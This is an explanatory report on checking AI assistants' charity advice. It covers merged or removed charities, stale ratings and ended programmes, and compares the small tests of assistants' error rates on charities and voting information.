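Breast Cancer Now is active, with an income of £59.27 million in the same year and 397 employees. One of its previous names is "Breast Cancer Care and Breast Cancer Now". Civil Society's *Breast cancer charities complete merger and appoint six directors* (2019) dates the completed merger of the two charities to 1 April 2019, and Breast Cancer Now describes Breast Cancer Care on its website as one of its "legacy charities". Breast Cancer Now gives its own charity number in England and Wales as 1160558.

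The assistant's advice is therefore more than seven years out of date. The donor can give to Breast Cancer Now through its website, but she should read about its work first, because her reason for giving may have been support for patients. The old charity's entry is mainly about that support, while the new charity's entry puts research first.

A merged charity may keep filing returns even when it has nothing to report. UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission launches Register of Mergers* explains that merged charities often had to keep a "shell" to receive legacies and gifts made out to the old name. The Commission set up a separate register of mergers in 2007 so that such gifts could pass to the successor automatically. Breast Cancer Care looks like one of these shells, although its entry doesn't give a reason. The register of mergers is also worth searching, but it includes only mergers that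 charities have reported.

### When the status misleads

A charity listed as "removed" may still exist under a new number. The Charity Commission's *Governance BREAST CANCER UK* shows that the Commission removed number 1088047 on 29 March 2022, and that the funds went the same day to Breast Cancer UK Limited, number 1138866. The charity seems to have become a company and received a new number. An assistant that gives the old number is wrong only about the number, while a checker who sees "removed" and calls the charity defunct makes a worse mistake.

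The Charity Commission removed Breast Friends, a group in Sutton Coldfield, from its register in December 2024 because it no longer operated. Its funds went to a local cancer support centre. Its entry still shows it as recognised for Gift Aid, so that status doesn't show that a charity is open. Breakthrough Breast Cancer appears under two numbers. The Commission's *BREAKTHROUGH BREAST CANCER* marks the older one, 328323, as removed. The newer one is still registered, even though Breast Cancer Now lists the charity among its predecessors.

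| Charity and number | Status in the register | Actual position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast Cancer Care, 1017658 | Reporting up to date | Merged in 2019 |
| Breakthrough Breast Cancer, 1062636 | Reporting up to date | Now part of Breast Cancer Now |
| Breast Cancer UK, 1088047 | Removed | Funds passed to a company of the same name, 1138866 |
| Breast Friends, 1059584 | Removed | Closed in or before 2024 |

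These four examples show that a checker should read the income figures and registration history as well as the status. They are hand-picked, so they don't indicate how often the status misleads.

The US revocation list can mislead in a similar way. If a charity loses its exemption and later regains it, the IRS leaves its name on the list, because the law requires a permanent record. A donor who searches only that list will think that a working charity's exemption has lapsed. To avoid this mistake, a donor can check the Publication 78 data or the charity's newest determination letter, the document in which the IRS recognises an exemption. A reinstated charity has a letter with an effective date on or after the date of revocation.

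### Real organizations with no entry

Many genuine organizations are missing from the list a donor would naturally search, often for harmless reasons. The donor can usually check them another way.

The simplest reason a search can miss a real charity is that the charity uses a trading name. Publication 78 data contains only official names, so searching for the trading name won't find the charity, even if it has used that name for twenty years. Searching by EIN solves this, provided the number comes from the charity itself.

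Local chapters often depend on a national body's tax exemption. According to the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the code "GROUP" in the IRS's deductibility data marks a central organization whose local units can also receive deductible gifts without being listed separately. A donor who can't find a chapter in the data should look up the national body and ask whether its exemption covers that chapter.

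US churches don't have to apply for recognition of their exemption, and the IRS's master file leaves out those that never applied. Nonprofit Issues reports an estimated 320,000 uncounted churches, or one for every five charities the IRS counts. A missing entry is therefore very weak evidence against a church. In England and Wales, the register may leave out charities with an income below £5,000, as well as "excepted" and "exempt" charities, according to the government's *Search the charity register*. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own registers.

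Some projects have a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives gifts on the project's behalf. The project may have its own name, staff and website but no registration number. Its donation page should name the sponsor, which the donor can look up. If an assistant gives the sponsor's number for the project, a strict checker would mark the answer wrong, but the gift could still reach the project.

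### Groups that cannot register

Other groups are missing because registration is too difficult for them. For *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) interviewed 27 leaders and active members of 17 charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants in Canada, Europe, the UK and the United States. Five groups had registered with a government, six had registered only with an institution such as a university or community centre, and six had no legal registration at all.

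One woman had raised money for vulnerable children in Iran and wanted to register. A lawyer told her that the requirements became stricter once "Iran" appeared on the file, and her group gave up because it lacked the time and money. PayPal blocked the account of another group, based at a university, when donors mentioned Iran in their comments. That group then began to register, but five years later it still hadn't finished. The researchers recruited people through the first author's social media accounts and referrals, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of such groups are unregistered. But it gives good reason to think that unregistered groups do real charitable work.

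These groups are hard for an assistant to find or describe. One participant said her group had supplied drinking water systems to tens of villages but rarely had time to post reports online. She asked, "how does AI find us?" Another found a Telegram post claiming that her charity had sent $40,000 to a religious institute, but she said the two had no connection. An assistant searching for a little-known group could find little besides an accusation like that.

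Mokhberi and colleagues note that directories such as Charity Navigator and GuideStar include only officially registered organizations. A group missing from the register will therefore be missing from these directories too, so searching them as well adds little evidence about whether it exists.

The decision is still difficult because some of these groups, like fraudsters, accept cash or transfers to personal accounts. Some groups work with an intermediary that can issue tax receipts. The donor can then ask for the intermediary's name and registration number, check them in the register, and ask the intermediary directly whether it collects for the group. Without an intermediary, she has to rely on people she trusts who know the group's work and on any spending reports the group can show her.

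An assistant that finds no entry for a charity should tell the donor which register it searched and under what name, and should not conclude that the charity is fake.

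## Checking that a rating or programme is still current

A charity can pass every check in a register and still differ from the assistant's description of it. Its four-star rating may date from 2022, or it may have ended the programme the donor wants to fund. A donor can check the rating on the evaluator's website and the programme on the charity's own. Both kinds of site keep old pages online, so the donor also needs to check the date of the page.

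### What each verdict means and how long it lasts

Charity Navigator combines its metrics into a percentage and converts that into zero to four stars. Its *Giving with Confidence* (2026) lists 49 metrics in four areas, called beacons: accountability and finance, impact and measurement, leadership and planning, and culture and compensation. Few charities have scores in all four. Charity Navigator's *CN Annual Report FY25* (2026) lists 242,627 rated charities, of which 242,179 had a score for accountability and finance but only 9,784 had one for impact. The other three beacons had 56,404 scores in total, so at least 186,000 charities, more than three-quarters of those rated, had stars based on accountability and finance alone.

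An assistant that cites four stars to prove that a charity's programmes work may therefore be wrong even if the rating is current. Donors seem to care how many beacons a rating covers. In a survey cited in NonProfit PRO's *Charity Navigator Announces Methodology Update, Enhances Nonprofit Evaluations*, 80% of Charity Navigator's donors preferred a four-star charity with all four beacons to one with a single beacon. Each charity's page now shows how many beacons are complete.

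GiveWell recommends particular programmes, so its endorsement of a charity's vitamin A supplements doesn't extend to the charity's other programmes. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends a small number of animal charities, each for two years. ACE says in *How We Evaluate Charities* that its aim is "not to rate or grade all organizations", so a charity's absence from the list is not a bad review.

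BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Guide* (2026) has separate marks for charities that are accredited, that failed any of the 20 standards, that gave too little information to verify that they met one, and that didn't take part. An assistant could easily mistake the last mark, "Did Not Disclose", for a failure, but taking part is voluntary.

In 2023, charities could keep a Candid seal for two years without updating their information. Under the stricter rules in Candid's *2026 Seals of Transparency guide* (2026), they have to update it every year.

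| Evaluator | What a good verdict means | How long it lasts | Where to find the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity Navigator | The charity scored well on the metrics for which there was data | Until new data or a new method changes it | The financial year-end on the rating page |
| GiveWell | A programme very probably does a lot of good per dollar | Until GiveWell changes its list | The "Last updated" line on the list |
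| ACE | Extra donations to the charity should do unusually large amounts of good for animals | Two years | The year of the award, in ACE's November announcement |
| BBB Wise Giving Alliance | The charity met all 20 standards | Generally two years | The "as of" date in the printed guide, which comes out twice a year |
| Candid | The charity shared a certain amount of information | About a year without an update | The year of the seal |

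A two-year recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) can lapse and later return. ACE recommended Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, a Brazilian group that promotes plant-based food, in 2020 and not again until November 2025. The statement "ACE recommends it" was true in 2021, false in 2024 and true again by the end of 2025. ACE's *Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025* (2025) names six charities seeking to renew their recommendation. Three of them, Faunalytics, Legal Impact for Chickens and New Roots Institute, are not on the list of recommended charities that followed.

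Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) lists ten recommended charities, five of which received that status in 2024. The status lasts two years, so theirs ran out around November 2026, when ACE was also due to announce the results of the round described in Mak's *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026* (2026). A donor who finds the 2025 list in December 2026 should look for its replacement. She should also be careful with announcements of charities "under evaluation", since one charity in the 2025 round withdrew before ACE finished assessing it.

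Two current ratings can also disagree. CharityWatch complains in *F-Rated Charities Receive Top Ratings & Seals From Nonprofit Trade Associations* (2023) that charities it grades F hold top ratings from rival evaluators. If an assistant calls a charity "top-rated" without naming the evaluator, the donor can't check the rating.

### How old a new score is

Charity Navigator takes its financial data from Form 990, the annual tax return. Charities often file it eight to ten months after their financial year ends, and Charity Navigator typically receives the data from the IRS three or four months later. It then publishes new ratings about every other month. For a charity whose financial year ended on 31 December 2024, the steps would look like this:

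| Step | Time taken | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charity files its return | 8 to 10 months | August to October 2025 |
| Charity Navigator receives the data | 3 to 4 months | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Charity Navigator publishes the score | Up to 2 months | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| The next year's score replaces it | 12 months | November 2026 to April 2027 |

The score is 11 to 16 months out of date when it first appears and 23 to 28 months out of date when the next one replaces it. An assistant that fetches the slower charity's page in December 2026 will find a score for a year that began almost three years earlier. A charity that stopped work in January 2025 could receive a new score, based on 2024, more than a year after it closed.

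Information that charities submit can be older still, because Charity Navigator removes it only after four years. A star rating may combine finances from 2024 with answers about leadership from 2022. Under Charity Navigator's *2024 Rating Update Schedule*, a charity that missed the mid-January deadline for its leadership data had to wait for the 8 April update.

### GiveWell's 2022 list

In August 2022, GiveWell dropped five programmes from its list of top charities: GiveDirectly's cash transfers to poor people and the deworming programmes run by the END Fund, Evidence Action, SCI Foundation and Sightsavers. All five kept operating, but an assistant that still calls any of them "a GiveWell top charity" is wrong.

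The reason was a change in GiveWell's criteria, described in *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*. To qualify, a programme now had to have had GiveWell's support for at least a year and to have received at least $10 million that GiveWell directed to it in one grant, or $20 million over several. It also needed a high likelihood of significant impact and a use for more money that GiveWell judged cost-effective enough, which then meant ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

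Deworming is very cheap, but it failed on likelihood because GiveWell thought there was only a small chance that it led to large income gains later in life. GiveDirectly failed on cost-effectiveness because charities had to be ten times as cost-effective as its own programme. GiveWell had sent GiveDirectly almost no extra money since 2015, yet kept it as a "top charity" for about seven more years.

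GiveWell wrote that its views of the five programmes "have not changed" and called them exceptionally strong, so an assistant would also be wrong to tell a donor that GiveWell had decided deworming doesn't work. One reader made roughly that mistake in a comment on the announcement, congratulating GiveWell on changing its mind about the evidence. Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell replied that only the criteria had changed.

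Organizations that had relied on the old list had to update their own recommendations. Giving What We Can published *Update to our recommended global health and development charities* (2022) the same month. Green (2022) reported the change in October in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, written for Devex, a development news site.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, marked "Last updated: September 2025", has four programmes, the same four that remained after the 2022 revision:

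| Programme | Organization | GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, 2022–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | New Incentives | $4,500 |

Although the list has been stable, GiveWell's advice on how to give has changed. In 2022 it mainly recommended the Maximum Impact Fund to donors who wanted to be confident of a strong impact, and that September it renamed the fund the Top Charities Fund. In a later post, *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell recommends the All Grants Fund, which can also support programmes that aren't on the list. An assistant that suggests the Maximum Impact Fund is using advice from before the autumn of 2022.

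### No Lean Season

An ended programme is harder to spot if the charity that ran it is still active. No Lean Season lent farm labourers in Bangladesh about $20 each so that they could travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. It was developed by Evidence Action, which also runs deworming and safe water programmes. GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017.

No Lean Season offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and 158,155 in 2017. Trials in 2008 and 2014 had found that the support increased migration and income, but a trial of the 2017 programme found no effect on either. GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness as a result, according to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. In 2018, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that the programme should come off the list of top charities.

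Evidence Action stopped raising money for its No Lean Season programme in November 2018 but kept running it while researchers carried out another trial. It then ended its contract with the local partner over bribery allegations, which investigators couldn't confirm. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one or two years, according to Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*. In 2019 the charity decided that other work was a better use of its time and money.

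| Period | Programme | GiveWell top charity? | Open to donations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2017 to late 2018 | Running | Yes | Yes |
| Late 2018 to mid-2019 | Running | No | No |
| Since mid-2019 | Ended | No | No |

A check of Evidence Action's registration or star rating would not reveal any of this, and the old descriptions are still easy to find. A November 2018 GiveWell page calls No Lean Season "one of our top charities", and GiveWell's review (GiveWell, 2018) describes the loans in the present tense. Scaling Community of Practice's *Evidence Action* lists No Lean Season among the charity's current programmes. An assistant could cite any of these pages accurately and still mislead the donor.

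A page that reports a closure can be out of date in other ways. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* told donors in 2019 that leftover money would go to Deworm the World, "a GiveWell top charity". Deworm the World lost that label in 2022, along with other deworming programmes.

Evidence Action's *Exited programs* is the clearest page for a donor to check. It covers No Lean Season and three other projects, including Winning Start, a literacy programme in Kenya that was put on an "indefinite pause" in 2019 and then wound down. Most charities probably don't publish a list like this. A donor can instead look for the programme in the charity's latest annual report, or ask the charity whether it still runs the programme and can restrict a gift to it.

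### When the method changes

A charity's score can change even when the charity hasn't. In September 2023, Charity Navigator found about 9,000 charities whose finance scores had been lowered by an abnormal 2020 or 2021, and dropped that year from their three-year averages. For example, yearly scores of 90, 30 and 90 would have averaged 70 before the change and 90 after it.

The same update lowered scores for equity practices. Charity Navigator changed the scoring range for its checklist of these practices from 80–100 to 73–100, so a charity that reported three practices now received 77, at least three points less than before for the same answers. In April 2024, Charity Navigator stopped rating donor-advised funds, which hold money until donors choose where to give it. An assistant might wrongly interpret the missing rating as a sign of misconduct.

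Charity Navigator made a bigger change in 2026. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) bases some metrics on the quality of charities' answers, where charities used to earn credit just for answering, and adds metrics for workplace policies and board-approved budgets. The scale still runs to four stars, so a rating from 2025 looks just like one from late 2026, but the two aren't directly comparable.

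Beacon names can help date a score. Charity Navigator renamed "Culture & Community" to "Culture & Compensation" and "Leadership & Adaptability" to "Leadership & Planning". An assistant that uses the earlier names may be working from an old rating, although Charity Navigator still uses them in some of its material.

### Alerts beside a rating

Charity Navigator posts alerts on charities' pages when there are reports of misconduct or legal trouble. In the year covered by its annual report, it issued 217 new alerts and updated 146. It considers removing an alert if no substantive new information appears for a set time that depends on the alert's level.

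| Alert | Main reasons for it | Review for removal after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review Before Proceeding | Reported concerns, but no known legal proceeding | 12 months |
| Proceed with Caution | A reported lawsuit or charges still pending | 18 months |
| Proceed with Increased Caution | Reported bankruptcy proceedings, or a legal finding of illegal conduct | 24 months |
| Giving Not Recommended | No charitable tax exemption, or a legal finding of substantial fraud or misrepresentation about the charity's work | 36 months |

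A charity with the most serious level of alert can't have a star rating, but one with an alert at any of the other three levels can still have four stars. An assistant that reports only the stars may leave out an alert the donor would want to know about. This can happen even with current data, because Charity Navigator's *Integrate Trusted Charity Data* offers ratings to other companies' software but lists alerts as "coming soon".

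Charity Navigator bases its alerts on news reports and regulators' announcements and doesn't investigate the allegations itself, so an alert doesn't prove wrongdoing. It may also remove an alert only because nothing new has come out, so a removal doesn't prove that the charity did nothing wrong.

Charity Navigator's page about itself shows how quickly an alert can change. In March 2026, the Alaska Beacon reported on a lawsuit in which Alaska accused crowdfunding websites of using charities' names without their consent. Charity Navigator gave itself a "Proceed with Caution" alert over the lawsuit. After a settlement in August, the page had a "Review Before Proceeding" alert instead, and it showed 100% on each of seven accountability metrics. An assistant using the earlier version of the page would describe the settled case as pending, and one that read only the metrics would miss the case.

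Some of Charity Navigator's guidance is also out of date. One help page describes an older system of low, moderate and high concern as "new", just above the definitions of the four current levels. If an assistant reports that a charity is of "moderate concern", the donor should check the charity's page for a current alert.

### A short procedure

1. Open the evaluator's current list or rating page from its home page. An old review on the same website isn't enough.
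2. Find the date of the verdict. For Charity Navigator, use the financial year-end, because the score may be much newer than the data behind it.
3. Check whether the evaluator has changed its method since then. If it has, don't treat a higher or lower score as evidence that the charity has improved or declined.
4. Make sure that the verdict covers the programme the assistant named, and that the charity still runs it. If the newest mention is more than a year or so old, ask the charity.
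5. Read any alert on the page, along with the news report or court document it cites.

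## What existing tests show about error rates

No one has published a count of how often assistants name charities that don't exist, have closed or are listed with the wrong ID number, so any estimate of the error rate has to come from other tests. The tests on charities are small, and most looked at which charities an assistant names, not whether its facts were right. The best measurements of a similar problem come from voting, where about one in seven of assistants' answers to practical questions was outdated or wrong in October 2026. The error rate for charity advice could be higher or lower, and it probably depends a lot on whether the donor or the assistant picks the charity.

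### Tests on charities

Hollander and Meyers Emery supplied the names of real organizations in their August 2025 test, so it could only reveal errors about real charities, not invented ones. The AI tools often mistook jokes for facts, but with 11 organizations and two questions about whether to support each one, "often" might mean only a handful of answers per tool. The tools mostly left the decision to the user and pointed to the nonprofit's Candid profile, where a careful donor could have corrected some of the mistakes.

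Joey and Lorenzo (2026), in *Answer Engine Optimisation*, let the assistants choose the charities. On 31 January 2026 they spent an hour asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched evidence-based recommendations. The average score was 4.3 for "what are the best charities in the world", 2.2 for a question about the best non-profits in Africa and 1.3 for one about how to help animals.

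The scores don't show that assistants make more mistakes on narrower topics. The answers about animals did badly because they covered pets and wildlife and hardly mentioned farm animals, which is a disagreement about which causes to support. The Africa answers listed the largest charities when the question asked for the best. Joey and Lorenzo also acknowledge that their scoring was biased towards answers that mentioned effective altruism.

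Joey and Lorenzo found that ChatGPT took most of its Africa answer from a single web page, and the link to that page was broken. They inferred that ChatGPT had read the page earlier and was working from memory, but the page may have moved since a search company last visited it. Either way, a donor couldn't have checked the answer against its source. They also noted that some answers mentioned GiveDirectly. An answer that still called it a GiveWell top charity would be out of date, but the scoring wouldn't have penalised it.

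In May 2026, another user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked seven models, in ten configurations, where they would give money and which jobs were morally best. The scores measured how closely each answer followed effective altruist ideas and how highly it ranked causes such as global health, so an answer could get top marks while recommending a charity that had closed. According to the follow-up discussion, rewording "where would you give it?" as "what would you do with it?" seemed to change the answers noticeably, so a test that uses a single wording may not represent what donors see.

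The only test of local charities is even smaller. In *Does ChatGPT Know Who You Are?*, Kline, a designer in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, asked the free version of ChatGPT for the best small nonprofits in the area. ChatGPT linked to a nonprofit's own website only 40% of the time and otherwise relied on sites such as local directories, a news station and, for one charity, Wikipedia. Kline was interested in the sources and didn't check the descriptions. But she knows the area and didn't question whether any of the groups existed, which is weak evidence that ChatGPT hadn't made them up.

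Kline also summarizes a larger study by Whole Whale, a digital agency. When its researchers asked about broad causes such as education or cancer research, AI models recommended only the largest organizations and often cited evaluators such as Charity Navigator. Her summary includes no error rate.

### Studies of which charities get named

Marketing firms have published several rankings of charities by how prominently they appear in AI answers. The rankings can be mistaken for accuracy tests because they include percentages and long lists of prompts.

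Everything PR News' *Red Cross Owns Nonprofit AI* (2026) ranks charities by a modelled "Citation Share" across five AI tools and 62 questions that donors might ask. It gives the American Red Cross 9.4%, St. Jude Children's Research Hospital 8.2% and UNICEF USA 6.8%. The publisher estimated how much each tool relies on sources such as Charity Navigator, newspapers and Wikipedia, adjusted the estimates to fit citations it had observed, and used them to predict which charities the tools would favour. The appendix describes the study as "not a live-query measurement".

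The figures also contradict each other. The shares of the top 20 charities add up to 78.3%, leaving 21.7% for the rest, but the study lists the rest at about 14%. Everything PR News' *The Nonprofit Trust Layer*, which seems to be about the same study, ranks Doctors Without Borders first with 14% and the Against Malaria Foundation third with 10%. In the first version, Doctors Without Borders has 6.1% and the Against Malaria Foundation isn't in the top 20. According to a third article from Everything PR News, the study "measured" more than 600 responses, which seems inconsistent with the appendix.

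Even a careful count of citations wouldn't give an error rate. A charity's share rises whenever an assistant names it, whether or not the assistant gets its number, status and programmes right. The publisher also chose 28 real nonprofits in advance, so an invented charity could not appear in the ranking. *The Invisible Charity*, a report by the agency Platypus Digital on 15 prominent British charities, has the same problem. It scores each charity out of ten for how well it has adapted to AI search, according to UK Fundraising (2026).

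### Wrong answers about voting

Like charity records, voting rules differ from place to place and change without much publicity, and an official body holds the right answer. Several groups tested AI assistants on voting rules before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest of these tests. Researchers collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. They took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. The announcement doesn't give the sample's size, so the precision of these two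 figures is unclear.

Charity advice would probably have a gap like the one between 13.9% and 5.9%. If an assistant gets a charity's founding year wrong, for example, the donor's money still goes to the right place.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, separated outdated answers from other wrong ones. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voters' questions for each of ten states, with web search turned on. They had already written out a full answer to every question from official sources, and seven analysts graded the responses against these. Of the 900 answers in English, 6% presented old dates or superseded laws as current and another 6% were wrong in some other way. A further 16% were correct as far as they went but left out something that could trip up a voter.

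Half of the seriously wrong answers were outdated, even though the models could search the web. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, outdated answers made up 20% of the total. This is the best available evidence, though indirect, that search doesn't prevent an assistant from describing a closed charity as open.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) has much more encouraging figures. In autumn 2025, the researchers found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's. In January and February 2026, they found none in 402 answers. However, Google had started to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, with no sentences that could be wrong, which leaves at most 323 to check. Finding no errors in those is still a good result, but it is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 1%.

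At the high end, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates as high as 48%.

| Test | What it covered | What counted as a failure | Rate |
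| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States United, early 2026 | 402 answers, ChatGPT and Google AI | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | 497 answers, ChatGPT and Google AI | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% to 8.2% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Questions about how to vote, seven products | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | The same questions | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
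| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 answers in English, six models | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | The same answers | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Election questions, four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Review in Wilkins, November 2026 | 3,000 voter guides | Basic information wrong | Up to 48% |

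Some of this spread comes from different definitions of failure. The same 900 answers have a failure rate of 12%, or 29% if incomplete answers count as failures. The length of the answers probably matters too. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 33% chance. A voter guide makes many claims, and so does a reply that recommends five charities and describes the work, rating and cost of each. The last figure in the table is a maximum, so comparing it with the averages above it would be misleading.

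Error rates differed widely between assistants. In Gardner's October sample, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that 89% of answers from ChatGPT's model, GPT-5.5, were accurate and complete, compared with 64% from Claude's Sonnet 4.6. The researchers advise against treating the differences as exact, because they asked each question only once and mostly used the developers' programming interfaces rather than the apps that voters use.

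This ranking isn't a good basis for choosing an assistant for charity advice. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now takes voter registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials and monitors changes. That may improve ChatGPT's answers about voting but not about food banks. Claude can use Candid's charity records if the user turns on the connector, but that wouldn't improve its answers about voting.

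Results also vary by language. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Donors who ask in languages other than English may well get worse charity advice too, particularly about charities that publish only in English.

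### Applying the voting figures to charities

The error rate could be higher for charities than for voting because no organisation maintains information on small charities in ChatGPT as Democracy Works does for elections, and journalists write far more about elections than about a village hospice. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that assistants mainly cited government sources when answering ordinary voters' questions. There may be no official page about a charity's programmes, only the charity's own.

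However, de la Fuente and colleagues picked their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were about to, which made their test a hard one. By contrast, most charities don't close or lose their status in a given year.

The most important difference is probably who chooses the subject. A voter in Arizona needs Arizona's rules, even if the assistant knows them poorly, but a donor who asks where to give lets the assistant pick charities it has plenty of good information about. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of the charities that fit a request have closed, and that the assistant fails to notice one closure in five. If it otherwise chooses evenly among them, about 0.6% of its recommendations will be defunct. If a donor instead names one of the closed charities and asks whether to support it, the assistant will wrongly treat it as open 20% of the time. The same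 assistant could therefore look reliable in one test and poor in another.

The voting figures are therefore a better guide for donors who ask about a particular charity than for donors who want suggestions.

### Invented names and closed services

Most of the voting questions were about dates and rules, so the answers are weak evidence of whether assistants invent organizations. Which?, the British consumer organization, ran a more relevant test, putting 15 questions about personal finance to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. When asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT sent the testers to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. When asked for the best savings rates, it named a savings product that had never existed.

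The first mistake is the same kind as recommending a defunct charity, since it sends the user to a body that has closed. The second resembles inventing a charity when asked for "the best". Both happened with ordinary questions that the testers had chosen from search trends, so these errors can occur without trick questions.

These tests don't give a usable error rate, though. Two errors in 15 answers would be 13%, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Which? gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 58%. An answer with one outdated detail could lose a few marks and still be mostly right, so the score doesn't mean that 42% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

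Google objected that 15 questions aren't a representative sample. OpenAI said its own testing with search turned on produced different results. This may be true, and it would fit the idea that ChatGPT is more likely to suggest a closed service when it answers from memory. But de la Fuente and colleagues found outdated answers even with search on.

States United's questions about candidates are a useful comparison because, like a donor's request, they call for a list of names. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. In Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still file, every written summary from either product was incomplete. But the people ChatGPT named were real candidates. If assistants' answers about charities follow the same pattern, a donor who asks for local charities is more likely to get a short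 list of real ones than a list padded with invented ones. But candidates for governor get a lot of press coverage, so this is only mildly reassuring for requests where just one or two small charities exist.

An assistant can also recommend an organization that someone else made up. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. That figure is a maximum, and the average across all the runs could be much lower. In the same experiment, about half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers repeated a question. If charity suggestions vary as much, a tester who asks once and finds only real charities has seen just some of the charities the assistant would recommend to other donors.

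### Famous charities and local ones

Because models see far more text about famous charities, errors should be more common for local and specialist requests. The small tests of charity advice fit this. The Against Malaria Foundation came up reliably when Joey and Lorenzo asked about the best charities, and according to Kline's summary, Whole Whale saw only the largest organizations in answers about broad causes. When Joey and Lorenzo asked about Africa, ChatGPT relied on the single page with the broken link. None of these tests compared error rates for large and small charities, so they show only that assistants tend to name well-known charities when the request allows it.

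Fame probably protects much better against invention than against outdated information. Breast Cancer Care was a well-known charity, and years of pages still describe it in the present tense, as is likely true of the Pensions Advisory Service. People also keep looking for well-known names after the organization has gone, and Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fake copies of a closed British shoe shop's website. Models can get even very widely published facts wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 midterms as 4 November, a day late.

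A local question can also lead to a more careful answer. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers when States United asked for the nearest polling place, compared with 33.6% for the other questions. According to States United, ChatGPT didn't have the voter's address, so it had to send the voter to the official lookup tool. An assistant might refer a donor to a register or local directory when asked about hospices in one small town, but answer a question about cancer charities from memory. That difference would disappear if the assistant were confident that it could name the town's hospices itself. Nobody seems to have tested this with charities.

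Gardner's results are another reason for doubt, since she reports that accuracy depended more on the platform than on the question. But her questions were all about elections and candidates in close races, a much narrower range than charities, which run from UNICEF to a village food bank.

Invented charities and wrong registration numbers are probably concentrated in local and specialist requests, while closed charities, ended programmes and stale ratings are likely to be more evenly spread. Even if local requests have a much higher error rate, they may not produce most of the bad advice, because so many donors ask about well-known causes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 donors ask about well-known causes and 2% of them get a wrong charity, while the other 100 ask local questions and 15% of them do. The questions about well-known causes would then produce 18 wrong recommendations and the local ones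 15.

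## How to measure an assistant's error rate on charities

A small team could produce the missing count of nonexistent and closed charities, and asking the questions would cost little. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, paid $20 to send a model 2,010 requests for doctors, nursing homes and other local services without web search, and $163 to repeat them with web search. At those prices, the 1,200 answers in the plan below would cost about $55. Most of the expense would come from checking the charities. If the answers name 800 different charities and two coders each spend ten minutes on every one, the checking will take about 270 hours in total.

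### Two audits to copy

The best example to follow for collecting and coding the answers is a mental health study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which asked 41 language models which treatments they would recommend. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, each in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and paired each version with each of five questions to make 285 prompts. Every model received every prompt three times, which produced 35,055 responses. Another model then extracted each treatment named and recorded whether the response recommended it or advised against it.

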